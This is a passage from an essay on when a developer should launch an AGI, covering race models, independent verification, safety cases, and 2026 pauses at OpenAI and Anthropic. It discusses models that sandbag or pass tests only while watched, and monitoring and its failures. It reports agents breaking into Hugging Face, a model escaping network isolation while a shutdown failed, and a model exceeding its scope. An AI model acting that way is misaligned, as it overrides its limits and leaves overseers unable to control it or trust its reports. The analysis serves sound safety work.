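The New Indian Express compares this with a race model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the players' beliefs, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. The newspaper places Amodei's essay in another case, which the researchers call "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse, but cutting its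 supply of chips doesn't make it stop. If that is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more to stop the sprint than export controls, but the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing that evidence. Export controls would still give the leader more time to pause safely, because a laggard with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, whatever it believes.

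Checking compliance with an agreement would be difficult too. The arms treaties of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but China would have to let them into its companies.

Another objection is that pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers, who can't afford to comply with it. That may well be true, and customers would pay more as a result. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, a race with fewer teams is safer, so the reduced competition that makes pacing look like a cartel may also be part of how it improves safety. This is a reason for a government to set the limits, since the companies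 would otherwise choose how much competition they face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He concedes a tension in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

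So he rejects the argument for launching early when the rival is another company, but keeps part of it when the rival is a dictatorship. For a dictatorship, *r* would have to include the chance that its system works perfectly and keeps the regime in power forever. This raises *r* but not *q*, and it doesn't show that an American launch would stop a Chinese one.

### Should careful people take part at all?

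Coxon's main complaint is that Anthropic has accepted the race. He called this a hubristic gamble that people shouldn't start from a private company's Slack, and said it would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. In an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he said people used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. He gave up money to say this, because he left after four months, before any of his shares vested.

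Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This admission damages the argument about rivals. A careful company may still be safer than a careless one when neither has a plan, but the gap between *p* and *r* is probably smaller than the careful company's staff would like to think.

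Coxon and Amodei agree more about what should happen next. Coxon thinks accidents like the Hugging Face attack have made deals between American companies more achievable. He is less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and says that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. This is the deployment problem applied to an individual's job. Benton doesn't reject Amodei's approach. He thinks that even holding progress at today's pace could be a win, and he was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that Amodei names as a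 possible evaluator.

In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted. He argues that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. By late November he wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

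This doesn't quite answer the argument, because a company can be unprepared and still be less dangerous than its rival. If a rival were certain to launch at 30 percent risk, and launching first at 10 percent risk were certain to stop it, launching first would still be better. Bengio would have to reply that rivals are not certain to launch, and that everyone who joins the race makes them more likely to. He seems to believe this. He compares the present to 1946, when the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. That failure makes the plan an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that countries will stop together.

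The effect of his advice to leave also depends on who takes it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage where a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his departure slows the race a little. A safety researcher's departure may make the company slightly more dangerous without slowing it. Bengio answers that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it isn't slowing the race enough. He acknowledges real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Staying is easier to defend for someone who could delay a launch than for someone who only makes it a little safer.

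None of this gives a developer with a finished AGI a way to find out what its rivals will do. Benton points out that a company could lose control of its systems, or set off runaway self-improvement, without the public ever knowing, and he doubts that governments will restrain an industry whose work they can't see. The companies can't see each other's work either, so a developer that launches because of a rival is relying on its own estimate of *p*, which it has an interest in keeping low, and on an estimate of *r* for a system it has probably never examined.

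## Should a developer refuse to launch without independent verification?

Under the refusal rule, the developer does not launch unless independent verifiers have found its safety case sufficient. This takes the final judgement about *p* away from the developer, which profits from a low estimate.

If the evidence is missing or unclear, the developer doesn't launch the system. The developer has to show that launching is safe enough, even if critics haven't shown that it is dangerous. People outside the developer check the evidence. They have access to the system and its records, are competent to understand what they find, and have nothing to gain from a launch. They can also block the launch, and the developer can't overrule them.

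"Safe enough" still allows some risk. The reviewers compare the evidence with a limit that somebody else, ideally a legislature, has set beforehand.

The rule also has to cover launches inside the company, which can happen months before public release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory independent evaluation of frontier models before public release, but that evaluation could come after an internal launch. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2028, goes a little further by making large developers review their risk assessments before significant internal use as well as before deployment, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

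### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a system won't cause severe harm in a stated use. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports each one. Assumptions fill the remaining gaps. One might be that staff will read the alerts a monitor sends. A reviewer can accept all the evidence and still reject the case, because the evidence may not support the claim it was offered for.

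Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Such harm, it argued, would require both stealth as good as that of the best humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and Gemini did badly on tests of both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the case failed. They praised it as unusually explicit but raised objections to every part.

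| Part | What DeepMind offered | What the reviewers attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gemini can't cause severe harm through scheming | DeepMind doesn't define severe harm, or explain which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model and for what |
| Argument | Severe harm requires both abilities, since ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs | One faulty update can do enormous damage without any stealth |
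| Evidence | Low scores on tests of each ability | The tests overlap, and nothing rules out that the model underperformed on purpose |
| Assumption | Oversight works on an AI roughly as it works on an employee | An AI works faster than people and may produce more than they can check |

The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody in either company was hiding anything. The CrowdStrike example is hard to dismiss. Knight Capital is weaker because it falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths.

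The reviewers thought the scores moderately supported the claim that Gemini was bad at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The case also had no clear expiry date, even though DeepMind keeps trying to make its models more aware of their situation because this makes them more useful.

Feakins and his co-authors have a more basic complaint, which is that most safety cases AI researchers have written so far argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made a crash unlikely, and testing is one step among many. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written at the end to approve a decision already made. If training produces an AGI's goals and nobody can read them, the developer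 has few such design decisions to point to.

### The night before Challenger

People who want to launch tend to ask for proof of danger when they should ask for proof of safety. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch of Challenger would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C).

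NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's management reversed its position, though its engineers still disagreed. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project, refused to sign the launch approval, so his boss signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe. They couldn't, because the forecast temperature was far below any in their data. Under the refusal rule, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

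The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent trouble with the O-rings or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known. NASA had introduced a formal launch constraint in 1985 after a seal failed, but the manager who imposed it waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

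Thiokol was a separate company from NASA, but NASA was its customer. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract is in much the same position.

We can't tell from one disaster how often managers are wrong to overrule their engineers, since nobody holds an inquiry into the launches that go well. Waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA very little harm, while delaying a safe AGI could lead to many deaths. But the Challenger managers knew the astronauts personally and had every reason to want them to survive, and they still asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

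### What a passed test is worth

Careful reviewers with no stake in the result make mistakes too. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a system is unsafe. A test passes 90 percent of safe systems and 40 percent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such systems, 63 of the 70 safe ones pass and so do 12 of the 30 unsafe ones. Bayes's rule gives the chance that a system is unsafe once it has passed:

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%

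Passing the first test roughly halves the risk that a system is unsafe, to 16 percent. Passing a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's halves the risk again, to about 8 percent. But if the second test misses the same problems, the 12 unsafe systems that passed the first test also pass the second, and the risk stays at 16 percent. A second team of reviewers therefore adds little if it runs the first team's tests.

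A system would have to pass five independent tests to bring the risk below 1 percent, and a safe system would fail at least one of them 41 percent of the time. A better test would be more useful than several poor ones. If only 4 percent of unsafe systems could pass it, a single pass would lower the risk to about 2 percent.

The figures also depend on unsafe systems failing more often than safe ones. If misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well until it ends, they will pass as often as aligned ones, and a pass will leave the risk at 30 percent.

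Letting the developer choose which results to show makes matters worse. If an unsafe system gets three independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

A safe system will almost certainly pass at least once. Someone who knows only that the system passed at least one of three tests should therefore put the chance that it is unsafe at about 25 percent. If it passed all three, the chance is about 4 percent.

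A developer can get extra tries by rerunning a test, or by approaching several reviewers and hiding all but the most favourable review. It can also retrain the system after each failure, which may be worse, because this might teach the system to pass without making it safer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for auditors, and want auditors to choose their own measures. Reviewers could also require developers to register every attempt before it starts and publish the failures.

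### Is this just a ban?

The calculations give a rough idea of how much a good test would help, but nobody has a good test for an AGI's goals. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Deception by a superhuman system would probably be harder to detect than deception by a company.

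Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit this technology. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood dangers. A safety case can't rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety about the failures that matter most. If they are right, no AGI with unsolved foundational problems could pass independent verification today, and the refusal rule would in effect ban launching one.

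Supporters can accept most of this. If no engineer can tell whether a bridge will hold, closing it is a sensible result of requiring an inspection. The ban would also end once reviewers could verify that the system is safe, which gives developers a strong reason to fund the research. Until then, developers could keep using the system for limited work under monitoring, since this is not a launch.

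The objection is more serious if verification might never become possible. Suppose a developer could launch today at a *p* of 20 percent, or wait ten years hoping that reviewers can then approve a system with a *p* of 1 percent. If they can't, the developer never launches. For someone who counts only people alive today and accepts Bostrom's 1,400 years, waiting is better only if the chance that verification arrives is above about 90 percent. If *p* is 50 percent today, that threshold falls to about 55 percent.

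Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival needs much less confidence, because people who are still waiting after ten years can change the rule. A law could require the legislature to reconsider the limit at fixed intervals, which seems better than leaving developers to decide when they have waited long enough.

### Who would the reviewers be?

Many supposedly external AI audits are hybrids, according to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite. The developer chooses the auditor, pays for the work, sets its scope, and may be able to block publication of a bad result. Suggested remedies include public or pooled funding, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.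 New York State Senate's *S. 10373* would similarly keep a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time afterwards.

Some of these remedies make it harder to find competent reviewers. Few people can judge a frontier system, and many of them learned how at the companies they would be judging. Joe Benton, for example, moved from Anthropic to METR. A long cooling-off period would make reviewers like him more independent but also reduce their number.

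Government reviewers don't need the developer's money, but they face political pressure. Third Way warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models through.

Even honest reviewers can share the developer's assumptions. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to avoid this by working separately before any discussion and by writing "counter-cases", structured arguments that the system is unsafe. A regulator could go further and pick at least one team that expects the developer's approach to fail.

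A safety case written by AI may be convincing but wrong, a risk Bowkis and colleagues warned of in automated safety research. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a system write a short statement of what they do and don't understand. The approver would have to explain the safety case, use it to predict what would happen if something changed, and revise it when someone found a flaw. The method is still provisional, and the researchers haven't yet tried their tests of this understanding on real decision-makers.

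Even poor outside reviewers may be better than none, since a developer that assesses itself has every conflict of interest an outside reviewer might have. The exception is a reviewer whose approval makes everyone else stop checking for problems. If a captured reviewer passes every system, its approval is no evidence of safety, but it may still make the public and the developer's own staff less careful.

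### Secrecy, delay and rivals

In a 2010 online discussion about the Singularity Institute, one participant worried about bugs in a Friendly AI but not about selfish builders, since everyone would want the AI to be friendly to everyone. The participant thought the only way to find bugs was to have many qualified people look closely. But if word got out that a powerful AI was nearly finished, they expected organisations that didn't understand it to interfere and groups with worse motives to try to steal it. The participant was torn but thought secrecy was safer.

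Today's leading companies announce what they are building, so the secrets left to protect are the weights and the methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Reviewers could also examine a model's weights inside a secure computing environment without being able to copy them. Restricting access further would make theft harder, but Ziosi and colleagues report that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks. Reviewers also need to keep some secrets from the developer, because a developer that sees their tests can train its system to pass them.

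Inspection still involves a trade-off, but a rough comparison favours it. Suppose letting reviewers in adds a 1 percent chance that someone steals the system, and a thief's launch would be catastrophic half the time. That adds half a percentage point to the risk. In the earlier example, a second independent pass lowered the chance that the system was unsafe from 16 to 8 percent, which lowers *p* by four points even if only half of unsafe launches end in catastrophe. The balance would change if the reviewers lacked good tests or the building were poorly secured.

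Another participant in the 2010 discussion wanted the examination done during development, arguing that this would be faster and more thorough and would save more lives. This is good advice, and it fits what Feakins and colleagues say about aircraft. The participant also opposed pausing a finished project if people could examine it while it ran, but that approach only works if the system can't yet do anything irreversible.

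The review of DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of how long verification might delay a launch. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on one round of comments about one type of risk. About 15 million people die worldwide in three months. If *p* is 20 percent, a three-month review is worthwhile under the waiting rule for people alive today if it lowers *p* by more than 0.2 percentage points. A useful review should easily do that. A five-year process would need to lower *p* by about four points, and some reviews would fail to do so.

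The effect of a verification rule also depends on what happens when reviewers are late. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. If it had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could release every model unevaluated. Under the refusal rule, a developer would have to wait for the review, so it would at least want the agency to have enough staff.

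Rivals are the hardest problem for a developer that adopts the rule alone, because a less careful company may launch before the review is finished. A law would cover every developer in the country, and agreements between governments could extend it to other countries if they included some way to monitor foreign projects. Until then, holding back is a mistake only if the rival would probably launch, its system is more dangerous than the developer's, and the developer's own launch would stop the rival's.

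A developer with a finished AGI is in a poor position to judge any of those things, so it could let the reviewers judge them too, and launch an unverified system only if they agreed that waiting was more dangerous. Evaluators who worked inside several companies, as Amodei proposes, would know far more about rival systems than any one developer does. This exception to verification would need strict limits, since every company would apply for it.

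### When a weaker rule would be better

Some proposals include reviewers but don't let them veto a launch. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several. A federal proposal called GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block such a deployment, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. An annual compliance audit like the one in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) instead checks whether a developer has followed the rules and its own published framework, but a developer can fully comply with a framework that is poor.

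Letting reviewers advise is better than giving them a veto if they often raise false alarms and the developer knows something they don't. In the earlier example, a system that fails the test has a 72 percent chance of being unsafe. A developer would need very good private evidence to overrule that result, and it could usually show that evidence to the reviewers. Advice is most useful to developers who would be careful anyway.

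A developer could also let an internal committee veto a launch. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Such a committee can act faster than outsiders and may know more. But Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, so the committee's review is not independent verification.

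A developer could instead set thresholds in advance and follow them without outside verification. This works well for systems that are clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe, where a full review would waste months. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only one part of risk, so we can't tell how dangerous a system is just by measuring what it can do. If we could, thresholds would be better than refusal for other systems too. Some companies stop when a system crosses a threshold, while others add safeguards and continue. Many companies also leave out the margin for error that regulators ask for.

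There is also no agreed way to add up the risks. A system that stays just within a 1 percent limit on each of five independent dangers has almost a 5 percent chance of causing at least one of them. A developer that controls its own threshold can also waive it, as NASA did with its launch constraint.

In a staged release, the developer gives a system a little more freedom at a time and watches what happens. This can reveal failures that appear only in use, as OpenAI found when the persistence of its long-running model gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Suppose limited use exposes four out of five unsafe systems and raises no false alarms. If no problem appeared, a 30 percent chance that the system is unsafe would fall to about 8 percent, as much as two independent tests would achieve. Staged release is therefore better than refusal for someone who believes that dangerous systems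 make small, visible mistakes before they make large ones, and that the developer can reverse every stage. It works very badly against a system that behaves well until it has enough power. A developer that isn't sure which kind of system it has can release in stages while each stage is reversible, then apply the refusal rule before the first irreversible one.

The remaining alternative is to ask whether the system is good enough for a particular job. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs. An investor might hire a financial adviser for their expertise even though they charge more than she would like. In the paper's model, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating,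 and its "reach", meaning the problems and options it has access to.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she can't tell which. Letting him decide would lower her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

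Greater reach can reverse this. In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice, but he can also open two boxes that contain only gains. Alice would average about 0.7 from her own boxes, and Bob would average 1.9 from his. She should hire him even if he is mildly misaligned and keeps 1.2 for himself. However, an agent with more reach may also find boxes with far worse things in them.

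Letting the agent handle every possible decision is much more demanding. Even if the two share the same values, Alice must have what the model calls total trust:

E(*X* | Bob expects *X* to be at least *t*) ≥ *t*

Here E is Alice's expectation, *X* is any payoff and *t* is any number. For example, whenever she learns that Bob expects a payoff of at least 10, she must expect at least 10 too. If their values might differ, she needs more. In every choice that might come up, Bob must prefer whichever option she would prefer after learning everything he believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that this requires nearly perfect alignment.

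Under this model, delegating particular jobs is better than refusing to use the system at all, as long as each job could do only a little harm at worst and the benefit of the agent's knowledge or reach outweighs the harm from its misalignment. The refusal rule already permits such jobs because they aren't launches. A launch is much closer to delegating everything, since a launched system has enough freedom to choose many of its own problems.

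The model also assumes that both sides follow their beliefs and values consistently, which today's AI systems may not do. The developer still needs some way to estimate the system's values. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial and error when to delegate, but warn that this helps less as the stakes rise. Trial and error would work for a coding task that a developer can assign a thousand times and check.

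## How have developers decided so far?

No company has yet had a finished AGI to launch or hold back, so the best evidence of what one would do is how it has treated weaker models. The leading developers wrote rules for those models years ago, and in 2026 they had to start applying them.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that would keep the risk at each level acceptable. If models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

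Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February. Firstpost reported that the company said it would "no longer abide by" the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy adopts the argument about rivals. Anthropic would now keep developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

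Anthropic promised more openness in place of the pause. It now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and a series of Risk Reports, which outsiders review. The reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers how they are selected and what access they get, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it found that its safeguards had fallen behind, while the new one mainly requires it to disclose the finding.

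Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the change conceded that people had easily got the impression that the company's commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replied that employees had told them exactly this more than a dozen times, and had said outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, but a promise to stop is most useful when a developer has strong reasons not to stop, and Anthropic withdrew this one partly because competition had given it such reasons.

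OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs those safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, but a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

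The thresholds cover three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Deliberately doing badly on tests, undermining safeguards and self-replication are "research categories", which have no thresholds yet. A badly misaligned model could therefore stay below both thresholds as long as it wasn't too good at biology, chemistry, hacking or AI research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, partly fills this gap with three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But the framework describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and its section on accepting risk gives no number.

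### Clauses about rivals

Several developers also allow themselves to relax their standards because of what competitors do.

| Developer | What a competitor's conduct can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. |
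| Anthropic (2025) | It might lower its safeguards if a rival had a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, since its own addition to the risk would be small. |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | It may defend a deployment by comparing the added risk with what competitors' models already cause. |
| Meta (2025) | Its threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a model that merely matches a rival's might not count. |

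The case for these clauses is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, withholding a second model that has it achieves little, because a terrorist needs only one helpful model. But each misaligned AGI adds a separate chance of catastrophe.

OpenAI's version lets it lower its safeguards most of the way to a careless rival's level, but no further, so two companies with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. A rule that requires only that the risk one company adds be small has no such limit, and it doesn't account for the industry's combined risk.

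### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

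Some of the details are more worrying than the totals. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. No company said what probability of a given harm it would accept, so none had committed itself to a maximum *p*.

There was almost no outside verification. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside check on their safeguards against misuse, and both made it optional. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

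The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Stelling and colleagues worked for SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, the one that came third. They also scored Anthropic before it dropped the pause commitment. They credit Anthropic for explaining that change at length, since xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification.

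California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks. That amount is trivial for companies of this size, and the fine also gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

### What developers held back in 2026

In the first notable case, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in April only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The restriction was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic made the decision itself and gave up some revenue. We can't learn much from this about the company's willingness to stop, because outsiders were using the model from the start.

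OpenAI's decisions in August are better evidence. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra. It then slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without proof that Astra was dangerous, because it couldn't show that the model was safe. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA wanted proof of danger before it would delay.

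Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company had used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested the model's behaviour in smaller runs. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered.

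OpenAI said it slowed down because of Astra's abilities and the incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Altman gave a more general reason in an interview quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

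OpenAI paused Astra but said early on that it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported. By 1 September it was planning to limit access to the model's advanced hacking features, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). The framework changed when and how OpenAI released the model, which is more than many critics of voluntary rules expected.

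Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies had different models, so both could have been right. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and its models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Within a month, Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

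Some of the pressure to pause came from staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

OpenAI's next pause followed an accident on 20 September. The research model that got round its network isolation was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post when it reached a public chatbot and sent it 18 requests for help. OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after they received an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August, the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.

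In its safety case for this training, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Ord and colleagues warned about this kind of failure.

OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also abandoned the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model did it anyway. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

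During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that is very careful about its scope may also give up too easily on difficult tasks (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

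This is the most encouraging of OpenAI's decisions. The company held back a finished product because of how the model behaved, whereas in August it had worried about what a model could do. Sceptics can point out that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Holding the product back also cost OpenAI fairly little, since it could keep selling its existing models.

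Anthropic followed on 30 November by pausing the general release of new frontier models and moving the start of its next training run from November to January. It also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model do AI research. Amodei said no particular danger had prompted the six-week delay, and he called the company's setbacks in launching models costly (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

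In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it paused anyway. A company evidently doesn't need a written commitment to show restraint. Without one, however, it can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders couldn't object that it had broken a rule.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. He still considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and thinks its strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence.

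None of these companies decided to give up on AGI. Amodei still opposes stopping, and Axios noted in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas in Bostrom's typical scenario the developer of a finished AGI should wait 1.3 years.

The pauses were short partly because the problems were fixable. OpenAI could close a gap in its network, then attack the repaired system to see whether the fix worked. Developers have no comparable test for whether they have correctly identified the goals a model has learned. The year's decisions show that companies will accept weeks of delay to fix a fault they understand, but they are very little evidence of what a company would do if the fault had no known fix and a rival was about to overtake it.

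### Who checks from outside?

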